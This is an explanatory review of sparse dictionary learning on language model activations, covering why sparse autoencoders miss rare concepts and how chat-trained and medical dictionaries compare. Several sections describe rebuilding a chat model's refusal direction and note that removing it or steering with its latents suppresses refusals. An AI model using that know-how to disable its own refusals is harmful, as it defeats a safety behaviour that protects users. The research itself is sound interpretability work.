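# Task-specific and semi-supervised dictionary learning on language model activations

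## What a sparse dictionary learns and why it misses rare concepts

Dictionary learning is a method for studying what goes on inside a language model. The model computes with long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly, and dictionary learning rewrites each list as a sum of a few items from a large learned set. Ideally, each item corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as French text, a city or an error in computer code. Researchers usually train the dictionary without labels, so nobody specifies which concepts it should contain. In task-specific and semi-supervised dictionary learning, they steer training toward a target through their choice of text, starting point, training objective or labels. One reason is that dictionaries trained without labels tend to miss rare concepts, which may be the ones an investigator wants to find.

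### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that appears in much of this research, has 26 layers, and its activation at layer 12 has 2,304 numbers. An activation can be thought of as a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A direction in that space is a way of moving the point by raising some numbers and lowering others in fixed proportions.

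Dictionary learning rests on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, so that the activation for a word in a French sentence lies further along some "French" direction than the activation for a word in an English one. A further hypothesis, superposition, is that a model can have more of these directions than it has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) explains that when directions overlap, a reading along one also picks up some of every overlapping concept that is present. This interference stays small as long as few concepts occur on any one token.

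In the smallest case, two concepts share a single number, which one pushes up and the other pushes down. If the two rarely occur together, the sign of the number nearly always shows which one is present. Shi and colleagues report that as the concepts become rarer, a readout that cuts off negative values recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) drew the practical conclusion that if each activation is a sum of a few unknown directions, an algorithm that looks for such sums has a chance of finding them.

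Some researchers now dispute this account. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that neurons in a much-studied image model seemed jumbled because of flaws in its architecture and weak tools, and that researchers can now understand most neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as a learned dictionary does. These results weaken the case for training a second network to untangle the first. They are less relevant to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output and from which many dictionaries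 take their activations. Cunningham and colleagues saw little reason to expect single coordinates there to line up with concepts. Dictionaries miss rare concepts because of how they learn, regardless of who is right about neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network with one hidden layer. The hidden layer, whose units are called latents, is much wider than the activation. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, or 32 for each number in the activation.

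Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and save the activations from one layer. For each activation x, the encoder then computes a strength for every latent i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The dot product measures how far x extends along the latent's encoder direction eᵢ, and bᵢ is a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, which switches most latents off. The decoder adds up what remains:

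x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that latent i contributes to the sum, and c is a constant offset. The directions dᵢ together are the dictionary, and x̂ is its reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the directions and offsets to make the following loss small, averaged over all tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this version. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty that increases with the strength of each active latent, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty multiplies each fᵢ by the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to match, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

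These formulas don't include human concepts, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a latent matches one, typically by reading the passages on which it is most active. Later designs still minimise average reconstruction error and mostly change how the network enforces sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token, BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch so that some tokens can use more latents than others, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

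### Scoring a dictionary

The simplest measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser dictionary, but Shi and colleagues cite work in which too low an L0 made latents blend concepts that tend to occur together.

Explained variance measures how much of the variation in activations the dictionary reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

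E is the average over tokens. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation.

Loss recovered tests the reconstruction inside the language model. Researchers swap the activation for its reconstruction halfway through the computation, let the model carry on, and see how much worse its next-token predictions become. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the formula, in which CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error:

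loss recovered = 1 − (CE with dictionary − CE original) / (CE with zeros − CE original)

"With zeros" means the researchers replace the activation with a vector of zeros. If the original error is 2.0, the error with the dictionary is 2.4 and the error with zeros is 10.0, then loss recovered is 1 − 0.4/8.0, or 95%. Some researchers use the average activation instead of zeros, which increases the error less. If that gave an error of 6.0, the same dictionary would score only 90%, so scores on the two scales are not comparable.

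High scores on these measures are limited evidence that a dictionary is good. A dictionary can raise its explained variance by capturing a large direction, even if the model makes little use of that direction. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary with 593 latents clustered around one large direction that, past the first token, had hardly any effect on the model's output. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) accordingly treats a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient. Korznikov and colleagues built dictionaries in which they kept the directions or the activation patterns at or near random values. On a test of how well a written description predicts a latent's activity, these dictionaries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

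A more basic problem for rare concepts is that all three measures are averages over tokens. A dictionary that has no latent for a concept that appears once in a million tokens can score almost as well on all three as one that does.

### Why frequent patterns take the latents

Training minimises an average too. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this into a problem of allocation. Suppose concept i appears on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, and that Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on those tokens when nᵢ latents serve the concept. With N latents in all, the best dictionary is the one that minimises

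Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σᵢ nᵢ = N

In the simplest case, a concept is either present or absent, and one latent is enough to capture it. When the concept is present, its loss is 1 without a latent and λ with one. A latent for concept i, which is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, therefore lowers the average loss per token by pᵢ(1 − λ). With N latents, the loss is lowest when each of the N most frequent concepts gets one and rarer concepts get none.

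Concepts also differ in how much error a latent removes each time they appear, but a larger reduction does little to offset rarity. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a concept appears once per million tokens and a latent for it would remove 10 units of error each time. This would reduce error by an average of 0.00001 units per token. A latent for a stock phrase from web pages that appears once per thousand tokens might remove only 1 unit each time, but its average would be 0.001 units per token, a hundred times as much. If only one latent is left, the loss falls further when it represents the phrase. A latent for the rare concept would have to remove 1,000 units per appearance to match that reduction.

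If the concept appeared a thousand times as often in the dictionary's training text and the phrase's frequency stayed the same, the concept's latent would be worth 0.01 per token, ten times as much as the phrase's. The dictionary would then learn the concept instead of the phrase, even though the language model and the concept's importance to the investigator had not changed. The calculation does not include that importance.

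Michaud and colleagues get their result by making the strong assumptions that each latent serves one concept and that different concepts occupy directions at right angles. They also point out that extra latents could be wasted if some concepts form a curve or surface instead of a single direction, because a dictionary can keep lowering its loss by covering a common concept of this kind with more and more narrowly tuned latents. In one of their simulations, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million concepts. They leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way.

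A shortage of latents cannot fully explain why dictionaries miss rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, whose frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 300,000, and trained four designs of dictionary with 3,200 latents each, enough for one per direction. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most frequent. The best design, TopK, recovered 43%. Differences in frequency don't fully explain the failures either. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK dictionary recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

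The learning rule is part of the difficulty. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show that the corrections to a latent's direction are proportional to how often its concept appears, so rare concepts get smaller ones. If one concept is a thousand times rarer than another, plain gradient descent takes at least a thousand times as long to remove the same share of error from its slowest direction as from its fastest. They built a sparse coding model that rescales the corrections to compensate and finds the active latents by repeated refinement instead of a single encoder pass. On artificial data with 16,384 concepts and as many latents, it detected the rarest quarter of concepts better than the standard designs did. On Gemma-2-2B, a single latent identified labelled concepts with 78.9% accuracy, against 77.4% for a released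 dictionary trained on 160 times as much text, but that figure is an average over 113 classification tasks and does not isolate rare concepts. The repeated refinement also makes the method take more compute to run.

### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence from a large model is Templeton and colleagues' May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never became active over 10 million tokens. In the largest dictionary, about 65% were dead, which left about 12 million in use.

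To test how complete the dictionaries were, the team gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming a concept and took the five most active latents on the final token. A language model described each latent, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even in the dictionary of 34 million latents, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

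They then took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared whether each concept had a latent with how often its name occurred in text similar to the dictionary's training data. Common elements almost always had a latent and rarely mentioned ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes a dictionary with around a billion live latents. Training that dictionary would also take much more text, if a concept has to appear some fixed number of times before it gets a latent.

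A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no dedicated latent, because several latents can specify it jointly. In the study's example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. The study also could not separate the effect of a concept being rare in the dictionary's training text from the effect of its being rare in the model's, because the two texts were closely similar. This second caveat matters more to anyone hoping to fix the problem with different text, since changing the dictionary's data should address only the first effect.

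### Searching, testing and the room between them

Researchers who train a dictionary without labels look for latents first and name the concepts afterwards. This can turn up groupings that few people would have thought to test for. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, was active on trains, ferries and tunnels, and also on wormholes. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends the method for this kind of work. But researchers have to search through a huge number of latents, the one they want may not be there, and a second training run from a different random start may produce a different set. Alternatively, a researcher can start with a named concept, collect labelled examples and train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from activations. The result is relevant by design, but it covers only what somebody thought to ask. Researchers have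 lately been under practical pressure to ask narrower questions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models, towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Guided dictionaries fall between the two styles. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the training data's coverage, the learning objective and the encoder's accuracy as separate limits on what a dictionary recovers. Guidance can change the data coverage and the objective, and it can also add labels.

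Changing the training text is the most direct remedy because it changes the frequencies in the worked example. A general dictionary is trained on broad text without labels. Training instead on text from one field or one kind of use, such as medical notes or chatbot conversations, produces a domain dictionary. In chatbot conversations, for example, a model's refusals of harmful requests are far more common than on ordinary web pages.

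Researchers can also try to capture rare concepts by changing the dictionary's starting point or its training objective. They can start with a general dictionary that already covers the common patterns, rather than with random directions, and train it further on a narrower target. They can also change the objective, for example by giving extra weight to the activations that the dictionary reconstructs worst. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that specialised sampling and an objective of this kind have both improved access to rare concepts.

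With labels, a concept no longer has to compete for a latent. A researcher with examples of toxic and harmless text can reserve one latent for toxicity and add a loss term that rewards separating the two. Toxicity then has a latent even if it is rare in the training text, but the researcher has to choose the concept in advance.

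## Dictionaries trained on chat data

To test whether chat data makes a better dictionary, several teams have looked at how well dictionaries capture a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests.

A base model is a language model trained to predict the next token across a large body of text. Training it further on instructions and conversations produces a chat model, also called an instruction-tuned model. A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed template, in which special tokens mark the start and end of each turn.

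To train a dictionary for a chat model, researchers choose whether to take activations from the base or the chat model and, independently, which text to run through it. They can run web pages through a chat model or chat logs through a base model, so a dictionary described as "for a chat model" may have been trained on text that contains no conversations.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) first compared two dictionaries trained on the same model with different text. They took activations from the middle of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small 24-layer model, and trained both dictionaries with identical settings, using 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens for each. One learned from the Pile, a public collection that they treat as web text, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of conversations with various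 chatbots. They put both datasets into Qwen's chat template, with each web passage as a user message, so both dictionaries trained on the template's special tokens.

They then tested each dictionary on both kinds of text:

| Dictionary's training text | Test text | L0 | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Chat logs | 57 | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| Web text | Chat logs | 75 | 95.1% | 75.4% |
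| Chat logs | Web text | 71 | 93.7% | 74.2% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 97.1% | 80.8% |

Each dictionary explained about 6 percentage points more variance than the other on the kind of text it was trained on, and used fewer latents per token. On chat logs, loss recovered was nearly the same, at 96% for the chat-text dictionary and 95% for the web-text one. Both scores are high because the metric uses zeroed activations as its baseline. Prediction error increased by 0.39 with the chat-text dictionary and by 0.50 with the web-text one. These figures are averages over only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens.

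Averages like these don't reveal whether a dictionary represents refusal, so the team built a test around a known target. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models: removing it stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. To compute this refusal direction r, Kissane and colleagues took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the activation x at the last token of each prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

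r = mean of x over harmful prompts − mean of x over harmless prompts

The subtraction cancels what the two sets of prompts have in common, such as the template, and leaves what separates them on average. The team then passed the same activations through a dictionary and took the difference between the average reconstructions. The decoder's constant offset cancels too, so the rebuilt direction is a weighted sum of the dictionary's own directions:

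r̂ = Σᵢ Δᵢ dᵢ

Here Δᵢ is latent i's average strength on harmful prompts minus its average strength on harmless ones. A latent equally active on both contributes nothing.

They scored r̂ in two ways. Cosine similarity measures whether r̂ and r point the same way, with 1 for a perfect match, and ignores their lengths. Relative squared error also penalises a wrong length. The chat-text dictionary did much better on both. A dictionary trained on the users' instructions without the chatbots' replies also had a higher cosine similarity than the web-text dictionary, although its training data was only 100 million tokens.

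A faithful reconstruction that uses hundreds of latents is of limited use to an investigator. The team therefore ranked latents by the size of Δᵢ, kept the top k, and used linear regression to fit a weighted sum of them to r. The web-text dictionary needed more than 32 latents to outperform a single latent from the chat-text dictionary.

The latents in the two dictionaries also activated on different text. In the chat-text dictionary, the two with the largest positive Δᵢ were active on the template's special tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the one with the largest negative Δᵢ was active at the end of harmless requests. In the web-text dictionary, the top latent was often active at the end of a chatbot's reply, and the second was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction was active on words such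 as "bomb" and "terrorists" anywhere in the request. The team describes these interpretations as shallow. Steering with the best refusal latent from the chat-text dictionary also suppressed refusals more effectively than steering with the best from the web-text dictionary.

These results fit the idea that a dictionary allocates latents to concepts according to how often they appear in its training data. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful text is fairly common in the Pile but harmful instructions are much rarer, so a dictionary with about 32,000 latents has room for one that represents mentions of harm but not for one that represents a harmful request that should be refused. They did not test whether a much wider dictionary trained on web text would close the gap.

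### Chat text against chat model

To separate the effect of the training text from that of the model, the team trained two more dictionaries on activations from the Qwen1.5 0.5B base model, using the same texts, template and settings. The target was still the chat model's refusal direction. For this task, the text mattered more than the model. The dictionary trained on base-model activations from chat text reconstructed the direction more faithfully than the one trained on chat-model activations from web text, and it had a single latent closer to the target.

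This could happen because r is a difference between prompts, and a base model could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without having been trained to refuse them. A dictionary would then need enough examples of such requests to learn a latent for the distinction, and chat logs supply them whichever model processes them.

The small experiment covered one concept in one model of half a billion parameters. Kissane and colleagues trained only one dictionary for each combination of model and text, so they could not measure how much a different random start or sparsity setting would change the results. They used the original ReLU dictionaries and don't know whether the findings hold for TopK or JumpReLU. They cite McGrath's claim of a similar result on a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. According to McGrath, a dictionary trained on the chat model with chat logs gave the most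 effective latents for chat applications, and changing either the text or the model made the latents less effective.

Very narrow training data may also make a dictionary less useful. In the comments on the post, a reader asked what would happen if the training text were almost all refusals. The reply was a guess that the dictionary would use its spare latents on niche combinations of the few concepts available, splitting one useful latent into many narrow ones.

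### Reusing a base model's dictionary

Training a new dictionary for every chat model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have asked how well a dictionary trained on the base model works on the chat-tuned version. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separately measured the effects of changing the text and changing the model in six pairs of models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents on base-model activations from 2 billion tokens of web-style text, then recorded how much variance the dictionaries left unexplained when the text or model changed.

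Switching the test text from web to chat, while still using the base model's activations, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Also switching to the chat model's activations added another 2–3%. The total increase was 5–10% across models and layers. Dictionaries trained on the chat models with chat text did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite having only a quarter as much training data. The change of text again did more harm than the change of model, this time to average reconstruction in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

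The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with very little loss in any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. If the earlier Qwen1.5 was also trained on a large amount of conversation, the base and chat models in Kissane's experiment were unusually alike, and the choice of model could matter more in other families.

Galichin and colleagues found that the small effect of chat tuning on activations only partly explains successful transfer. They ran identical text through the base and chat models of each pair and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13–17% of tokens depending on depth. Even on these tokens, the base dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was, with 30–70% of the squared error. However,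 only 10–50% of the latents active in either model on one of these tokens were active in both. They conclude that chat tuning mostly activates existing concepts in new situations. Other researchers put more weight on new concepts, and some train a single dictionary on both models' activations to look for them.

Refusal is another example of how little can be learned from an average. In Gemma-2-2B, the team tried to reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction from the base dictionary, which was trained on web text. Using the 8 latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in the chat model, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the true direction. Using 64 latents raised this to 0.51. Removing the 64-latent reconstruction from the chat model's activations still disabled refusal about as well as removing the true direction did. The base dictionary therefore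 contained much of what drives refusal, but spread across dozens of latents, as in Kissane's dictionary.

When Galichin and colleagues chose the latents by their activity in the base model instead, 64 of them reached a similarity of 0.34 and had little effect on refusals. Only 5 of the 64 were the same as before. The team interpreted this as evidence that chat tuning had caused the model to use different latents. But they gave the base model the instructions in a plain format and the chat model the instructions in the chat template, so some of the difference may come from the prompts. Kissane's team used the template for both models.

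*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) directly compares the two kinds of score, using dictionaries from Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind's public suite for the Gemma 2 models) that were trained further on LMSYS-Chat-1M at five middle layers. The further training hardly changed prediction error with the reconstruction in place, but it raised the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and true refusal directions from 0.86 to 0.98. Prediction error alone would therefore have shown almost no benefit from the chat data.

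Transfer also depends on the layer and on how much fine-tuning has changed the model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared base and chat dictionaries in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens rather than from left to right. With identical training settings, the base dictionary did about as well as the chat one on the chat model at five of the six layers tested, but did worse at the deepest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also reports weak transfer at the end of a network. A dictionary trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B explained only about 50% of the variance in the chat version's activations after the last block, over 549 prompts that the model had either refused or answered wrongly. The low figure could reflect the chat model, the unusual prompts, or both. Despite the mediocre reconstruction, the dictionary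 had some use, since steering with selected latents changed the model's behaviour in all 30 test cases.

The course project *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* examined models fine-tuned for mathematics and code. In a version of Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics problems, activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the base model's, and the base dictionary kept most of its quality. In a version of Gemma-2B tuned first for chat and then for Python, the similarity was 0.67 and the base dictionary did much worse. Two models are too few to establish that similarity predicts how well a dictionary transfers, and Galichin's results show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations that have shifted somewhat. Still, comparing activations is a quick check to make before reusing a dictionary.

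Researchers often accept the loss. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applied Gemma Scope's base dictionaries to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, citing earlier findings that they transfer well. For Llama-3.1-8B, it used dictionaries trained on about 64% web text and 35% chat logs, a mixture with far more conversation than ordinary pretraining text that still keeps general coverage.

### Keeping conversations separate

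Researchers who train a dictionary on chat text must also choose how to feed that text to the model. Standard training code joins documents end to end and cuts the result into blocks of equal length, often 2,048 tokens. One block can therefore contain the end of a conversation about cooking and the start of another about tax. Because a token's activation depends on the tokens before it, the cooking conversation changes the activations from the tax conversation that the dictionary is trained on.

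Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, proposed Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), which formats each conversation with the model's chat template and runs it through the model separately. They argue that unrelated text adds noise to each training update. If that noise averages to zero and is unrelated to the useful part of the update, it leaves the average update unchanged but increases the variance, so the dictionary learns less efficiently. The updates' signal-to-noise ratio in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began at 0.50 with FAST and about 0.25 with blocks, and after 100 steps it was 0.37 and about 0.24, respectively. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation lowered the ratio, which is consistent with their argument, though this test covered only the start of training.

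The main experiments used seven chat models from the Llama and Qwen families and compared web text in blocks, chat text in blocks, and the same chat text processed one conversation at a time (FAST). This design separates the benefit of chat data from the benefit of keeping conversations apart. Li and colleagues report squared errors as base-2 logarithms, so a difference of 1 means a factor of two. On the chat template's special tokens in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with ReLU dictionaries, the scores were 5.20 for web blocks, 1.51 for chat blocks and 0.65 for FAST. Moving from web to chat text cut the error about 13-fold, and separating the conversations cut it by a further factor of 1.8. With JumpReLU dictionaries, the factors were about 17 and 3.

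The gains were smaller over all tokens. In one configuration of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, FAST's error was about a sixth lower than with web blocks but only 2% lower than with chat blocks. In these examples, separation helps mostly on the special tokens. This gain is narrow, but it matters for work on refusal because the refusal latents in Kissane's chat-text dictionary were active on these same tokens.

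Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how consistent a pattern each latent showed in the five passages where it was most active. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1% of FAST's latents received one of the top two scores out of five, against 10.2% for chat blocks and 7.0% for web blocks. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FAST kept nearly all of its lead in reconstruction with conversations capped at 2,048 tokens, so the advantage did not come from longer contexts. But they trained every dictionary on only about 41 million tokens, a tenth of what Kissane's team used. A method that makes learning more efficient should have its largest advantage when training is short, so the gap might narrow with more data.

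### Chat data in public suites

Most researchers download a dictionary instead of training one, so the choices behind the large public suites affect much later work. Several of these suites contain no dictionary trained on conversations. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 dictionaries for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and tested how well they generalized to fine-tuned models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers six base models and the chat version of Qwen3.5-27B, but all of its dictionaries, including those for the chat model, were trained on samples of Qwen's pretraining data.

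He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, released dictionaries for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, but trained and evaluated them on educational web pages. This combination of chat model and web text performed worse in Kissane's comparison. The team still found latents that could steer the models towards refusing, but did not compare them with latents from a dictionary trained on chat text.

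Google DeepMind (2025) released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) first train a dictionary on the base model with pretraining text, then continue training it on the corresponding chat model with conversations. They take the user prompts from two public chat datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and have the chat model write the replies. Kissane's team had suggested using the studied model's own replies, since the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many different chatbots.

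Starting from the base dictionary makes training converge faster and lets researchers compare the two versions latent by latent, which is much harder when they start from different random directions. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every base dictionary in the release has a chat version, even though the team has deprioritized fundamental research on dictionaries after negative results on practical tasks. McDougall and colleagues ran most of their evaluations on pretraining text and give no before-and-after score for a chat concept such as refusal.

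## Dictionaries trained on one specialist field

Conversations with a chatbot can be about anything, so a dictionary trained on them still spreads its latents over many subjects. Some researchers instead limit the training text to a single field, such as medicine. A technical term that almost never appears on ordinary web pages is far more common in medical text, perhaps common enough to get a latent. An early example of this approach is *Beyond Label Attention* (2024), which trained dictionaries of 6,144 latents on 38,427 clinical notes, using a small language model built for medical text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) propose that researchers stop scaling up general dictionaries and train a separate one for each field.

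### Medical dictionaries for Gemma 2

O'Neill and colleagues combined six public datasets into about 195,000 medical questions with answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. About 94% of the examples came from MedMCQA, a collection of medical school entrance-exam questions. They formatted every example as a single string containing the question, the answer options, the correct answer and any explanation.

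They ran this text through Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and trained JumpReLU dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 20, using 49 million tokens for each. For the 2B model, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents, both with a target L0 of 20. For the 9B model, they tried seven sizes from 16,384 to about a million latents and raised the target L0 with size, from 20 to about 650.

At every L0, the medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general dictionaries for the same models. The team plots the scores but doesn't list them or say whether the gain is in percentage points or relative to the general dictionaries' scores. The medical dictionaries also had higher loss recovered, so at least some of the extra variance mattered to the language model's predictions.

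To score interpretability, the team sampled up to 1,000 latents from a dictionary. For each latent, GPT-4o-mini read 40 passages that activated it, from weakly to strongly, and described what they had in common. In a test called detection, a language model used the description to predict which new passages would activate the latent. The F1 score for these predictions combines precision (the share of predicted passages that activated the latent) with recall (the share of activating passages that the model predicted), and its maximum is 1.

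The medical dictionary had higher F1 scores, but in this comparison it also had more latents, 65,000 against the general dictionary's 32,000. In the team's examples, medical latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations scored 1.00 and 0.94, while general latents for the words "often" and "get" scored 0.98 and 0.99. A latent for a common word is easy to describe, so a high score does not mean that a latent is useful to a doctor. The medical examples also include a latent for "lapse", which was active on "prolapse" and seems to track part of a word rather than a condition.

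All the passages came from the medical dataset, and a latent needed at least 250 examples there to qualify. This threshold probably excluded general latents for topics such as a rare disease or maritime law, though one for "get" would have passed easily.

### Splitting the leftover error

O'Neill and colleagues' most interesting argument concerns what a dictionary fails to reconstruct. It uses a method from Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. If x is an activation and x̂ its reconstruction, the error is e = x − x̂. Engels and colleagues used linear regression to find the matrix B for which Bx best predicts e. This splits the error in two:

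e = Bx + (e − Bx)

Bx is the linearly predictable part of the error, and the remainder is the nonlinear part. If the language model represents a concept as a direction and the dictionary has no latent for it, the concept's contribution stays in the error, where a linear function of x can recover some of it. A large linear part therefore suggests that the dictionary is missing concepts it could have learned. In support of this reading, Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on each part, and those trained on the nonlinear part had worse reconstruction and less interpretable latents.

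On general text, they could linearly predict between 15% and 72% of the error in Gemma Scope's dictionaries. The share fell as dictionaries became wider or used more latents per token. Linear regression predicted the size of the error, ‖e‖², better, explaining 70–95% of its variance. They also added the linear prediction Bx to the reconstruction and measured how much of the original activations' variance was still unexplained. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer that O'Neill's team used, this nonlinear remainder stayed roughly constant at a given L0 as dictionaries became wider, so the extra latents reduced only the linear part of the error.

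In an accompanying essay, *Why mechanistic interpretability needs a paradigm inversion* (2025), O'Neill's team says that up to 70–80% of the error from general dictionaries is linearly predictable. With their medical dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, the error's direction and size were both harder to predict from x, and the nonlinear remainder was larger. These results, too, appear only as plots. The team concludes that the medical dictionaries had learned the linear structure that the general ones missed.

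That is a reasonable inference, but a larger nonlinear remainder is not a success in itself. The measures are related roughly as follows:

nonlinear remainder ≈ (1 − linear share of error) × total unexplained variance

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a general dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and 60% of that is linearly predictable. The nonlinear remainder is then 0.4 × 30%, or 12%. If a medical dictionary leaves 15% unexplained and only 10% of that is linearly predictable, its nonlinear remainder is 13.5%. The total error has halved and nearly all the linear part has gone, but the nonlinear part, which is hard to learn, has grown slightly. In their introduction, O'Neill and colleagues describe both parts as minimal for the medical dictionaries, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the nonlinear part was larger.

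### How fair was the comparison?

According to *Gemma Scope* (2024), each general dictionary was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, about 80 to 330 times as many as a medical one. The medical dictionaries' lead is more impressive given that they were trained on far less data. But the two sets also came from different training runs with different sparsity penalties. The team did not train a general dictionary on 49 million tokens of web text with their own code, a comparison needed to isolate the effect of the text.

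O'Neill and colleagues also report tests only on medical text, which favours the medical dictionaries. The chat experiment with Qwen1.5 tested two dictionaries on both kinds of text, and each explained about 6 points more variance than the other on its own kind. Without a similar comparison, how much the medical dictionaries lose on web text or in other fields is unknown, and the essay by O'Neill and colleagues lists transfer between fields as an open question. They also don't describe setting aside any medical text for testing, though memorisation probably added little, because 49 million tokens is about one pass through the dataset. The uniform exam format is a bigger concern. Part of the gain may come from answer options and other fixed elements that a general dictionary rarely saw arranged that way, much as the largest gains from chat data came on the chat template's special tokens.

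A single large direction can also inflate explained variance, and both Gemma models have one. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that one direction holds 70% of the activation variance in the middle of Gemma-2-9B and 78% in Gemma-2-2B. Suppose a dictionary for the 9B model reproduces that direction perfectly and explains 85% of the variance overall. The missing 15 points all come from the remaining 30% of the variance, so the dictionary explains only half of that remainder. O'Neill's scores don't separate the large direction from the rest. The medical dictionaries' gain was much more substantial than it looks if it was entirely outside the large direction, but it may have little to do with medicine if it was mostly along it.

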